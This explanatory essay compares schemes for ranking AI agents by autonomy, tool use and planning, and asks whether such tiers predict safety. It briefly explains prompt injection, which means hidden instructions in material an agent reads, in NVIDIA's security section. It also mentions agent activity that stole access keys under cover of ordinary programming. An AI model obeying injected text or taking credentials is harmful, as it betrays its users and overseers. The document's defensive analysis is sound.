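# Sorting AI agents into tiers by autonomy, tool use and planning: how the schemes are drawn and whether they predict safety

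## What agent tiers are and what they are for

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. An agent tier is one class in an ordered scheme for sorting such systems. Published schemes mostly have between three and six classes, often called levels. The schemes sort agents by some mixture of autonomy (how much an agent does between human interventions), the outside software an agent can call, and how far it plans ahead. Architects use tiers to pick a design, and risk officers use them to set supervision. Some researchers also treat a high tier as a warning of danger.

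The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines an agent as a system that accomplishes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic defines it as a language model that directs its own process and tool use. A script that runs every night and calls a model once would arguably fit OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's.

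### One request, three systems

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ExxonMobil that takes the instruction "find and fix data gaps" on a platform for live drilling-sensor data. At least three kinds of system could attempt a request like this.

A chatbot can only advise. The engineer describes the tables, and the model (the trained network that produces the text) suggests likely causes and drafts a query. The engineer runs the query, reads the result, decides on a repair and makes any changes to the database.

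A workflow follows steps that its designer set in advance. For example, a script searches for missing timestamps every night, gives the model the relevant job log, has it pick a cause from a list, and reloads the missing records if the designer approved that cause. The model picks the cause, but the code fixes the order of the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs its own course.

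An agent takes the request as given and works out the steps. It might list the tables, notice that one sensor went silent on Tuesday, open the logs, find a failed job, rerun it, count the rows again and try something else if the gap is still there. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes or needs a person. Planning here means breaking a goal into steps and revising them as results come in. Tool use means calling outside software to fetch information or change something. In this example, the tools are the database, the log store and the job scheduler. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and loop. The chatbot and the agent could contain the same model and differ only in scaffold and access.

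ExxonMobil's system passes the request to a component that detects gaps, then to one that reads the logs for a cause, then to one that triggers the repair. Zheng and colleagues place it at the fourth of five levels of capability, meaning what a system is technically able to do. The company runs it one level lower, with a person who monitors the outcomes, approves consequential actions and can reverse them, because an unsupervised reload can corrupt the data pipelines downstream. Zheng and colleagues would also accept a version in which the same system only recommends repairs and staff carry them out. The two versions differ in permission, which is what a system may do in a given deployment. Each version is a separate configuration, a particular combination of model, scaffold, permissions and approval rules.

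Permissions can also differ by kind of action instead of following a single level. Users of Anthropic's desktop products can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For the database, an engineer might let the agent read anything, require approval for a reload and block deletion.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is also a design choice. They hold an imagined agent's model, tools and environment constant and sketch how it would handle one research request at five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help, and at the highest the user only watches. As an example of an agent with a great deal of autonomy but very few powers, they describe one that runs all day in the background, unsupervised, and can call only a calculator.

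That example complicates the simple order of chatbot, workflow and agent. The nightly workflow changes the database while everyone is asleep, whereas an agent that must ask before every reload has less autonomy, although it plans far more. Anyone who combines planning and autonomy into one tier has to decide which counts for more.

### Three uses of a label

The oldest reason to sort these systems is to choose what to build. Anthropic advises developers to find the simplest solution that works and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. A single model call is enough for many applications. Workflows suit well-defined tasks, and agents suit open-ended ones where nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more, respond more slowly and make errors that compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing repairs a mistake, a three-step process succeeds about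 97% of the time and a fifty-step process about 60%. Real agents can do better because they can check a result and try again, but ExxonMobil's engineers still keep each component's chain of reasoning to three or four steps. Decisions about who approves what can be made later, but tiers used to choose a design have to differ in cost and reliability, and developers have to be able to assign them before there is any behaviour to observe.

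Tiers used to guide supervision have different requirements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that without gradations of autonomy, regulators and companies will hold very different agents to the same standards, burdening some needlessly and leaving dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. A label used for supervision has to describe the deployment, because the same model needs different supervision in a test database than in a production one. The label should change when someone changes the agent's permissions, and lawyers and risk staff also have to be able to apply it.

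Tiers can also lead to circular reasoning. If a tier means "a person approves each action", assigning it records a decision about oversight that someone has already made, so the tier cannot be the reason for that decision. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by using separate scales for capability and autonomy. Reviewers rate capability, which caps the autonomy they may allow, and then choose a lower level of autonomy if the risk is unacceptable. They judge the risk using the company's existing questionnaires, not either scale. A second ExxonMobil system is limited to advising engineers on oil-field equipment, although it could do more, because nobody can independently check its conclusions against ground truth or correct a wrongly sized part once it is down the well. The database system is allowed more autonomy because its repairs can be checked and reversed. Reviewers would need to know whether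 a system's work can be checked and reversed whatever its tier.

The most ambitious use of tiers is to forecast risk. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper that proposes scoring an agent's code without running it, calls assessment of autonomy crucial for understanding an agent's risks. Mitchell and colleagues went further in 2025 and argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, since risk increases with autonomy. Even sensibly defined tiers can serve this purpose only if they predict a separately measured outcome, such as how often systems in each tier take unsafe actions.

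Some evidence suggests that autonomy alone is only a rough guide to risk. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had the company's model, Claude, score 998,481 tool calls from customers' systems for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores over clusters of similar actions. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Ranking these two by autonomy would put the less risky one first. Other clusters fit the expected pattern of high autonomy with high risk, such as the theft of access keys under cover of ordinary programming, which averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. These examples show that the two scores can differ widely, but a handful of extreme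 cases cannot settle how closely they move together overall. The scores are also a model's estimates of what could go wrong, not counts of harm, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests.

### Where the levels came from

People have numbered degrees of automation since at least 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Computers of the time could take over for short periods under restricted conditions, with a person watching and ready to intervene. The report is best known for its list of ten levels of automation, which range from a person making every decision to the computer acting by itself and deciding whether to inform anyone. The levels describe how a task is divided between human and machine, but not how the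 machine works internally.

Most people know the idea from cars. SAE International, an engineering body, first issued its standard *J3016* in 2014. The 2021 version defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The level depends on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, who takes over when something fails, and whether the feature works only under certain conditions. The main divide is between level 2, where the human still does part of the driving, and level 3, where the system does all of it while engaged but may prompt the human to take over. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted these levels for AI agents, as did Mirsky (2025) in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*. Mirsky's examples range from a grammar checker (level 1) to a computerised agronomist that manages a farm's planting and harvest (level 5).

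The small print of the driving standard did not always travel with the ladder. Four of its rules matter for agents:

- Manufacturers assign levels according to what they designed a feature to do. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish the level from outside.
- The numbers do not rank merit or sophistication. Level 4 is not "better" than level 3, and a feature that falls short of level 4 is not for that reason unsafe.
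- The level belongs to the feature in use and not to the car. One car may offer level 1 cruise control and level 4 valet parking.
- Supervision does not lower the level. A level 4 feature on a test vehicle stays at level 4 even with a test driver ready to take over.

The last rule is the opposite of ExxonMobil's practice, where adding a supervisor lowers the allowed level of autonomy. Under the rule about merit, the driving levels explicitly carry no judgement about safety. Anyone who adapts them for AI agents and adds that higher levels are more dangerous is making a new claim, which the standard does not support. The standard also avoids the word "autonomous", partly because automated driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands.

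Agent tiers also come from a separate textbook tradition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, and sorts agents by how they work internally. A simple reflex agent responds to its current input by fixed rules. A model-based agent also keeps track of parts of the world it cannot currently see. Goal-based agents choose actions by whether they lead to a goal, and utility-based agents weigh how good each outcome would be. Older research on agent architectures, which Lassiter and Bent review, similarly distinguishes reactive designs, deliberative ones that reason over an internal model of the world, and hybrids of the two.

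None of this measures independence. A thermostat, which is about as simple as a reflex agent gets, runs for years without anyone approving its decisions, while a sophisticated planner may need approval before every action. Current tier schemes often take "plans its own steps" from the textbooks and "acts without approval" from the automation scales, so they can end up using one number to rank both planning ability and independence.

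### Three questions for any scheme

If two competent people read the same description of a system and put it in different tiers, the label reflects the reader as much as the system. Zheng and colleagues make consistency between reviewers a design principle, but they leave the study of how assignments vary to future work. They also admit that the boundary between perception and low-level reasoning, which bears on their lowest capability level, is blurred. Different schemes can also classify similar behaviour differently. When a central model splits a task into parts as it goes and hands them to other models, Anthropic calls the pattern a workflow. The ExxonMobil team treats much the same behaviour, breaking up a goal and directing specialised components, as the mark of its second-highest capability level. A rater who knew both documents could reasonably hesitate over where to place such a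 system. Measuring agreement also requires correcting for chance, because two people guessing evenly among three tiers would match a third of the time.

Some differences in behaviour between tiers follow from the definitions. For example, a chatbot with no database access cannot delete a table. Experiments are useful for differences that the definitions don't settle, such as whether agents that plan their own steps break rules more often than workflows with the same access. Researchers usually look for these differences in measured safety, the share of test items on which a system's behaviour meets the test's definition of safe. Tiers have predictive validity if they forecast that share or the rate of real failures. However, if the higher-tier systems in a sample also run on different models, the model may explain the whole difference in safety between tiers.

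Does the label add anything to what is already known about the system? This is the hardest of the three to satisfy, and a short piece of probability explains why. Write *C* for a system's full configuration together with its environment, *T* for its tier and *U* for an unsafe action. If raters work out the tier entirely from *C*, then

P(*U* | *C*, *T*) = P(*U* | *C*).

An agent's tier summarises its configuration, so it adds no information for someone who already knows the configuration and how likely it is to go wrong.

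In practice nobody knows that probability for every configuration, so a tier label could still add information. Grouping similar systems into a tier might reveal patterns that a few test runs of each configuration would miss. A tier might also help a buyer or regulator who cannot see the configuration. The model's name is not enough by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the profiles of agents built on the same model can vary hugely with their tools and environment, and Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, not a fixed property of a model. But a permission list captures much of that variation, and so does a direct test. The important question is whether adding the tier improves a forecast already made from the model, the permissions and a test.

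## Choosing the criteria that separate the tiers

How a tier can help predict safety depends on the criteria used to define it, and these vary widely between schemes. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* defines level 3, its highest, as systems in which a model freely chooses its own steps. Feng and colleagues use five levels, and their level 3 describes an agent that does most of the work but keeps consulting its user. Published schemes commonly use one or more of five criteria: who controls the order of the steps, what the user does, how many tasks the system handles unaided, when a person must approve an action, and whether anyone can list the possible actions in advance.

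### Who controls the order of steps

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program's flow the model determines. At the lowest of its five levels, a "simple processor", the program only displays the model's output. In a "router", the model's answer selects one of several branches that a developer wrote. At the "tool call" level, the model picks a function and supplies its inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides whether to continue, so the program becomes a loop that runs until the model ends it. People decide which functions exist at these first four levels, but a "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

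This criterion captures how far a developer can predict a run, and anyone with the code can check most of it. Anthropic divides the same range only once, between workflows and agents, and its division does not always match the levels used by Mitchell and colleagues. For example, Anthropic counts the "evaluator-optimizer" pattern as a workflow. In this pattern, one model produces a draft, a second criticises it, and the round repeats. In Anthropic's example of a complex search, the second model decides whether further searches are worthwhile. A model therefore controls whether the program continues, which is how Mitchell and colleagues define a multi-step agent, one level below the top. A developer could truthfully describe such a loop as a workflow or as a highly autonomous system.

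The scheme also changes criteria at the fifth level, from control over program flow to the ability to create new functions. A chatbot that answers a sum by writing four lines of Python and running them in a sealed environment fits the short description of level five, while an agent that works for hours with a company's email and payment tools but writes no code stays at level four. Mitchell and colleagues surely have more autonomous systems than the chatbot in mind, since they elsewhere describe full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". But that phrase makes the top level depend on the agent's permissions rather than on program flow.

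### What the user does

Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how far an agent's developers intend it to operate without its user. They name each level after the user's role, and their example systems date from June 2025:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans the work and calls on the agent for particular jobs, as with Microsoft Copilot.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** Both sides plan and carry out tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point. OpenAI's web-browsing agent belongs here, although its name is Operator.
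- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over. Google's Gemini Deep Research is an example.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it gets stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature for a consequential action. The coding agent Devin is an example.
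- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. One example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft.

These levels help interface designers because each requires different controls. Level 2, for instance, needs a way to hand work back and forth, and level 4 needs a way to set the conditions for approval. The differences between neighbouring levels can be small. When writing up research, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

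The user's role is a poor guide to human supervision in systems with several agents. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever or whatever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. An agent that consults a second agent at every turn is therefore rated level 2 or 3, even if no person is involved. The levels also don't account for what the agent can affect, so Voyager, which builds things in a game, ranks above Devin, which can change real software.

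Even the step from level 4 to level 5 may matter little for safety. Feng and colleagues imagine a company testing whether agents can earn money on their own. A level 5 agent succeeds and a level 4 agent fails, so the company considers the level 4 agent safer. But if the level 4 agent would have succeeded after one simple approval, the two agents pose similar risks.

### How many tasks the system handles unaided

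Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based their autonomy scale on the driving levels. An A.0 system can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates. An A.1 system carries out a single automated task. An A.2 system handles a range of tasks, but the principal has to stay ready to take control. An A.3 system does most tasks independently and relies on the principal for critical decisions. An A.4 system does everything in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system does everything without oversight.

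Breadth indicates how much human work a system could take over, but the scale does not specify which tasks to count. The OECD's (2022) framework for classifying AI systems gives the example of a fraud detector that can freeze bank accounts. The detector does one thing, which suggests A.1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think periodic review may be enough at that level because the system's actions are predictable and tightly constrained. Yet the detector might freeze a thousand accounts overnight without anyone's approval. A rater who reads "all tasks" as all of the detector's own tasks could instead place it at A.4 or A.5. The choice of tasks also affects Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own rating of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They give it A.3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems, although it chooses every move itself.

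They do not expect autonomy to do all the work, and add three more six-step scales. The first is efficacy, which combines an agent's power with the kind of environment it acts in. An agent that can only observe scores E.0. For all others, let *i* be the agent's impact (1 for minor, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) and *j* its environment (1 for simulated, 2 for mediated, 3 for physical). In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who interpret or carry out its output. Every remaining score in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix then follows the rule

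E = *i* + *j* − 1.

An agent with comprehensive control of a simulated world therefore scores E.3, the same as a robot with a minor impact on a real room. The scale also has no obvious place for an agent that deletes a live database, since the loss is real and the agent causes it directly, but nothing physical moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave E.3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools because it acts mainly through people but can also operate other software directly. They call the scores heuristics and accept that the weights may need adjusting.

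Their scale for goal complexity runs from a single goal pursued directly (GC.1), through goals the agent must break into parts (GC.3), to goals it generates for itself (GC.5). Generality runs from one task (G.1) to the full range of human cognitive work (G.5). These scales let a rater record that the fraud detector is narrow and simple without having to call it harmless.

### When a person must approve

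The OECD took its four classes of "action autonomy" from a typology that began in aviation. With "human support", the system cannot act on its own output, and a person uses or ignores its recommendations. With a "human in the loop", it acts only if the person agrees. With a "human on the loop", it acts unless the person vetoes the action. With a "human out of the loop", it acts without anyone's involvement. The two middle classes differ only in whether the system acts when the person does not respond.

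Of the five criteria, this one is the closest to a plain fact about a deployment, and an auditor can usually find the answer in the settings. In its examples, the OECD rates a credit-scoring system as human on the loop, but notes that nearly every answer for a general-purpose text generator depends on the application, so a model can't be classified on its own.

An agent can count as human on the loop even when nobody could use the veto, as with a trading program that gives its supervisor a fifth of a second to object. The database agent with separate rules for reading, reloading and deleting does not fit any single class, so a rater has to classify each kind of action separately or pick one to represent the rest. The class also adds nothing to a full list of permissions, because it only restates the approval rules.

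### Whether anyone can list the possible actions in advance

*A Practical Taxonomy for Agentic AI Systems*, a blog post by a solutions architect, defines four tiers. In the first three, a developer can list before launch everything the system might call. A "bounded response" system looks something up, reasons once and replies. In a "structured graph", a model picks a path through a fixed set of steps. An agent with "bounded autonomy" has a goal and a fixed set of tools, and plans its own sequence of steps. The fourth tier, "open-ended", is for systems that find new tools or other agents while they run. Testers can write scenarios for a known list of tools, but an open-ended system's list may change after testing.

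NVIDIA uses a stricter version of the same idea and asks whether developers can list every *path* through a system. Level 0 is a single call to a model. At level 1, several calls follow a fixed order. At level 2, a model chooses among branches at fixed points, with no loops. At level 3, the model decides freely what to call and when to stop.

The two versions can disagree about an ordinary system. The blog post describes an agent that resolves billing problems with twelve tools. Its list of tools has twelve entries, so its actions count as known in advance. But if it makes one call at each step, there are

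12⁶ = 2,985,984

possible sequences of just six calls, even before anyone counts the different inputs to each tool. For the architect this is a bounded system, while for NVIDIA it belongs to the highest level.

NVIDIA counts paths because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. If there are few paths, a security team can trace where untrusted text enters and check whether it could reach a tool that sends email or spends money. In a system with a free loop, text from any step might influence every later step.

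An agent whose only tool is a command line can do nearly everything the computer can do, yet its one-item tool list would qualify it for bounded autonomy on a literal reading of the blog post. NVIDIA's criterion has the opposite problem. It places an agent that loops freely but can only call a calculator at level 3, although that agent could damage very little. NVIDIA accepts this, and notes that a fully autonomous system may be fairly low-risk if it has no sensitive tools and someone validates its output before use.

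### Autonomy, tool use and planning vary independently

Developers set these three properties in different places. Approval rules determine most of an agent's autonomy, its access list determines which tools it can use, and its model and scaffold determine how well it plans. Deleting an approval rule raises the agent's autonomy without giving it a new tool or improving its planning. Likewise, granting read access to another database doesn't change the approval rules. The following rough ratings show how much the three can differ within an agent.

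| System | Autonomy | Tool use | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that runs all day unsupervised and can only call a calculator | High | Low | Low |
| Agent with many tools that drafts a plan and asks before each step | Low | High | High |
| Fraud detector that freezes accounts without approval | High | Low, but powerful | None |
| AlphaGo in a match | Intermediate | None | High |
| Language model without tools that drafts a project plan on request | Low | None | High |

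Developers can vary the three properties independently, but the properties may still tend to rise together in the products people buy. A company has little reason to give forty tools to an agent that cannot plan well enough to use them, or to leave a weak planner unsupervised for a day. If the correlation were strong enough, a single ladder would be a fair summary for most purposes. It would still misplace the exceptions, and some of those, like the fraud detector, are systems a risk officer would want to know about.

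### What a single ladder loses

In Google's guide *Introduction to Agents*, Blount, Gulli and colleagues (2025) add one ability at each level. Level 0 is a language model alone, level 1 adds tools, level 2 adds planning over several steps, level 3 adds a team of agents, and level 4 adds the ability to create new tools and agents. Blount and colleagues also say that a model without tools can plan in great depth how to solve a problem, which fits poorly with adding planning only at level 2.

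The ladder also doesn't account for whether an agent needs approval or how serious its mistakes could be. An agent that pays invoices without asking anyone would be at level 1, because it uses a tool but plans nothing. That puts it below Blount and colleagues' example for level 2, an agent that finds a good coffee shop halfway between two offices. Teams of agents, at level 3, aren't always harder to predict than single agents. *A Practical Taxonomy for Agentic AI Systems* points out that a workflow can call five specialist agents in a fixed order and remain fully deterministic, in which case it is easier to predict than a single agent at level 2. The ladder would therefore be a bad basis for deciding which agents to monitor. It can still serve its stated purpose of helping architects decide what kind of agent to build, since they need to know whether a job requires planning or a team.

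Comcast, the American telecommunications company, does include approval, but merges it with reasoning, memory and tool access. At its level AG-3, an agent reasons over several steps, mostly reads data and may have a few low-impact write tools, and people approve most of its actions. At AG-4, it has full read and write tools and acts mostly by itself. An agent with full write access that needs approval for every action has the tools of AG-4 and the supervision of AG-3. If a cautious rater labels it AG-4 and someone later removes the approval rule, the agent becomes much more independent but its label stays the same.

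Ladders that merge several criteria have also confused the argument over whether autonomy is dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues say risk rises with autonomy, while NVIDIA says higher levels are not inherently riskier and most of the risk lies in the tools. Much of this disagreement comes from how they drew the levels. An agent at Mitchell and colleagues' highest level can write its own tools, so reaching that level gives it more power by definition. NVIDIA leaves tools out of its levels and assesses them separately. It compares its approach with a ladder from Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues work, and acknowledges that combining tool risk with program flow is a quick way to judge a whole system.

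On the remaining points, NVIDIA and Mitchell and colleagues largely agree. NVIDIA also holds that each increase in autonomy makes it harder to keep malicious data away from a sensitive tool. If so, autonomy multiplies the danger that tools create, and more of it would add far more risk to an agent with access to a bank account than to one with only a calculator. A single scale that combines autonomy with tool access cannot show this, because the effect of more autonomy depends on which tools the agent has. Neither source measured the effect. NVIDIA relied on its experience of securing such systems. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from surveys, case studies and news articles, and reasoned about how autonomy would affect values such as accuracy and privacy.

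Law and policy documents often make the same simplification. *Mind the Gap* (Jego, 2026) compares eleven regulatory texts and industry frameworks, including the EU's AI Act. According to Jego, they treat autonomy as a single quantity and confuse what a model can do with how the system around it works.

### One ladder or several axes

The alternative is to rate a system separately on several axes and publish the whole profile. Zheng and colleagues' separate scales for capability and autonomy are a small version of this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used their four scales to profile four older systems:

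| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

One system clearly outranks another only if it scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. By this rule, Claude outranks both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo outranks AlphaGo. The order of the other three pairs depends on how much weight each scale gets. Adding up the scores would put Waymo first with 14 and Claude second with 13, but the scores are only ranks, and there is no reason to count a step in generality as equal to a step in autonomy. Designers of single ladders usually don't state these weights.

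Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, take the idea of a profile furthest. Their unit is the platform, meaning the software on which people build or run agents, and they rate each one on six axes whose initials spell the name:

- **Architecture** has five patterns, from one long-running program to several agents that exchange messages.
- **Security** has four grades, from no built-in protection to the access controls and audit logs that large companies expect.
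- **Tool integration** distinguishes tools that developers fix at set-up, tools from a marketplace, tools that the agent discovers through a shared protocol, and large libraries of ready-made connectors.
- **Execution** covers a single agent in a loop, a conversation among agents, a graph with saved states, and a pipeline that responds to events.
- **Level of autonomy** runs from L1, where every action needs an instruction, to L5, where the system operates continuously without oversight.
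- **Deployment** is on the user's own device, on the user's server, in a vendor's cloud, or inside another application.

Li and colleagues state that a higher category is not generally better, and they decline to rank the eight platforms they rated. None of the eight both runs on the user's own device and has the highest security grade, although people who give an agent access to their private files might well want both. A single ranking would not have shown this gap.

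Li and colleagues also count it in the scheme's favour that all eight platforms received different profiles. This is a weak test because the categories allow 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 6,400 profiles, so eight platforms could easily all differ. The axes for architecture and tool integration alone separate all eight. The researchers wanted each axis to add information the others lack, but found that architecture and execution are closely linked. For example, both platforms that run as one long-lived program also run a single agent in a loop.

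Autonomy was the hardest axis to rate, with four of the eight platforms needing two levels or a range, more than on any other axis. The clearest case is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people instruct through messaging apps. Its designers intended a person to approve each action, which is L2 in this scheme. Many users choose "allow always" instead, which in effect moves it to L4, where an agent carries out complex goals from start to finish. A buyer who relied on the designed level would expect far more supervision than many installations have. The axis also mixes different criteria to some extent, since L2 depends on approval, L3 on staying within a set scope, and L4 on breaking down and completing whole goals.

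Rating agents on separate dimensions still requires choosing the dimensions. Lassiter and Bent use five: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (whether a system stays consistent over time). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four, and Li and colleagues use six. Only autonomy appears by name in all three schemes. Mitchell and colleagues use a single scale but also list nine other properties, such as how proactive an agent is and where it can operate.

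The best argument for a ladder is still that it groups similar systems. If a few hundred recorded failures were spread over thousands of possible profiles, most profiles would have none, and nobody could estimate a failure rate for them. A ladder is also easier to write into a company policy. But nobody can recover a profile's separate ratings from its tier, so it makes sense to record the ratings first and build tiers from them for a particular decision. Researchers can then also check whether the tier predicts failures any better than, say, the tool rating alone.

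### How many tiers to have

Many designers settle on three tiers, as in the scheme of LLM Agent, Agentic AI and Agentic Community from software architecture. Feng and colleagues' five levels show what a reduction to three costs. Five ordered levels have four borders between them and three tiers have two, so there are six ways to choose which borders to keep. Three of the six put three levels into one tier. The other three spread the levels more evenly:

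| Tiers | Levels merged | Distinction lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3–4, 5 | Operator with collaborator | Whether the agent only helps when called or does its own share of the work |
| | Consultant with approver | Whether the user shapes the plan or only clears obstacles |
| 1, 2–3, 4–5 | Collaborator with consultant | Whether the user can take over the work directly |
| | Approver with observer | Whether anyone approves consequential actions |
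| 1–2, 3, 4–5 | Operator with collaborator | Whether the agent only helps when called or does its own share of the work |
| | Approver with observer | Whether anyone approves consequential actions |

The first grouping puts Gemini Deep Research and Devin in the same tier. The second and third put Devin with Voyager, so their top tier includes both agents that must ask before a consequential step and agents that people can influence only by switching them off. A risk officer would probably want the first grouping because it separates these two kinds of agent. A designer of shared workspaces might prefer the second, which at least separates agents that only assist from agents with work of their own. All three groupings have a bottom, middle and top tier, so a reader can't tell from the label "middle" alone which distinctions a grouping keeps.

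*A Practical Taxonomy for Agentic AI Systems* began as a draft with three tiers: conversational, workflow and autonomous. The conversational tier failed because it described an interface. A chat window may sit in front of a fixed workflow, and an agent that investigates server faults at night may never chat with anyone. The autonomous tier failed because it put agents with a fixed set of tools together with agents that can find new ones, although testers can list every tool only for the first kind. The revised taxonomy splits the autonomous tier in two and treats the interface and the arrangement of agents as separate axes.

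The right number of tiers depends on how many different ways the people using them are prepared to treat agents. A company with only two procedures, automatic clearance and review by its security team, needs two tiers, and its main task is to put the border between them in the right place. Each extra tier adds another border on which raters can disagree, so the agents in it should be treated differently enough to justify the added disagreement.

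## A three-tier scheme from software architecture, step by step

Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, sort agents into LLM (large language model) Agents, Agentic AI and Agentic Communities. They wrote for architects of business systems, who have to choose components for a job and demonstrate to a regulator who is accountable for the result. They therefore assign tiers mainly to design patterns (reusable solutions to recurring software problems) and only indirectly to finished systems. Their catalogue has 46 patterns, compared with 18 in the earlier *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* from CSIRO, Australia's science agency.

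### Splitting an older class in two

The scheme refines an existing two-class taxonomy. In *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025) call a single program that does a specific task with tools an "AI Agent", and a group of such agents working towards a larger goal "Agentic AI". Their example of an AI Agent is a smart thermostat that keeps a house at a set temperature. Their example of Agentic AI is a house where separate agents monitor the weather, energy prices and security, and together decide to cool the rooms on solar power before a heatwave.

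The two classes differ in more than the number of agents. In Sapkota and colleagues' tables, an AI Agent carries out a specific goal, plans one step at a time and might learn to choose tools better. Agentic AI sets its own goals, plans over many steps and learns from outcomes. These traits don't have to go together. The tables' one-step planning doesn't fit AutoGPT, which they give as an example of an AI Agent, because it plans a market analysis, searches the web, compiles data on competitors and writes a report.

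Milosevic and Rabhi wanted to help architects decide between one capable agent and a coordinated group, so they split the upper class. They kept the name "Agentic AI" for a single agent with what they call "genuine agency", and created "Agentic Community" for groups, which can include people and which follow formal rules. The old AI Agent became the LLM Agent. "Agentic AI" therefore means a team in one paper and usually a single agent in the other. Milosevic and Rabhi summarise their tiers by seven characteristics:

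| Characteristic | LLM Agent | Agentic AI | Agentic Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Limited | High | Distributed |
| How it decides | Follows its prompt | Takes the context into account | As a group |
| Range of work | Particular jobs | Complicated jobs | Work shared among participants |
| Learning | Fixed | Continuous | By the community as a whole |
| Goals | Carries out what it is given | Formulates goals | Collaborative |
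| Who takes part | One component | One agent | Several, both AI and human |
| Formal model | None | None | ODP-EL community |

ODP-EL, in the last row, is a standard language for describing organisations. The scheme separates the first two tiers by distinguishing autonomy from agency. Milosevic and Rabhi define autonomy as working without constant supervision, and agency as autonomy combined with intentions, goals and adaptive behaviour. They say a format converter can have some autonomy but no agency.

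Most rows go from less to more between the first and second columns, then switch to a different kind of description in the third. "Distributed" autonomy is not a higher level than "high" autonomy, and "collaborative" indicates how many parties pursue a goal but not who chose it.

### How ReAct gets its tier

Every entry in the catalogue has an "Agent Type Rationale", a paragraph that justifies the pattern's tier by its autonomy, learning and coordination. The catalogue classifies 11 patterns (24%) as LLM Agents, 22 (48%) as Agentic AI and 13 (28%) as Agentic Communities. Milosevic and Rabhi think this distribution reflects a growing need for coordination in production systems. But the shares don't measure how common each tier is in the market, because a pattern found in one prototype counts as much as one found in many products.

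They print one entry in full, ReAct, which is short for "reasoning and acting". In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model alternate between writing a thought and taking an action. To answer a question that draws on several Wikipedia articles, the model might first write that it needs to find a person's birthplace. It then issues one of three commands: search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. The scaffold returns the result as an observation, and the model writes its next thought.

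The mathematical idea is short. An ordinary agent chooses each action from a set *A*, here the three commands. ReAct enlarges the set to

*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*,

where *L* contains every possible piece of text. An action from *A* produces an observation from outside. A thought *â*ₜ from *L* has no outside effect and only lengthens the context *c*ₜ, the record that the model reads before its next choice:

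*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ).

The model can use the thoughts as running notes to break up the task, track its progress or change its plan after a failed search.

Milosevic and Rabhi place ReAct in the Agentic AI tier because it chooses its actions in response to observations and changes its approach as results come in. They place the simpler Tool-Using pattern, on which ReAct builds, in the LLM Agent tier. In this example, the tiers are separated by a loop that lets the model decide what to do next after seeing what happened.

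Their definition of Agentic AI requires more than that, because such an agent "determines both what goals to pursue and how to achieve them". In Yao and colleagues' question-answering experiments, the researchers supplied the question, and the agent could not choose another. It worked until it answered or reached a limit of five or seven steps. The agent did set subgoals, such as finding the birthplace first, but if subgoals count, "formulates goals" means little more than planning. The first border then depends on whether the model or the code chooses the next step, which is how Anthropic already separates agents from workflows.

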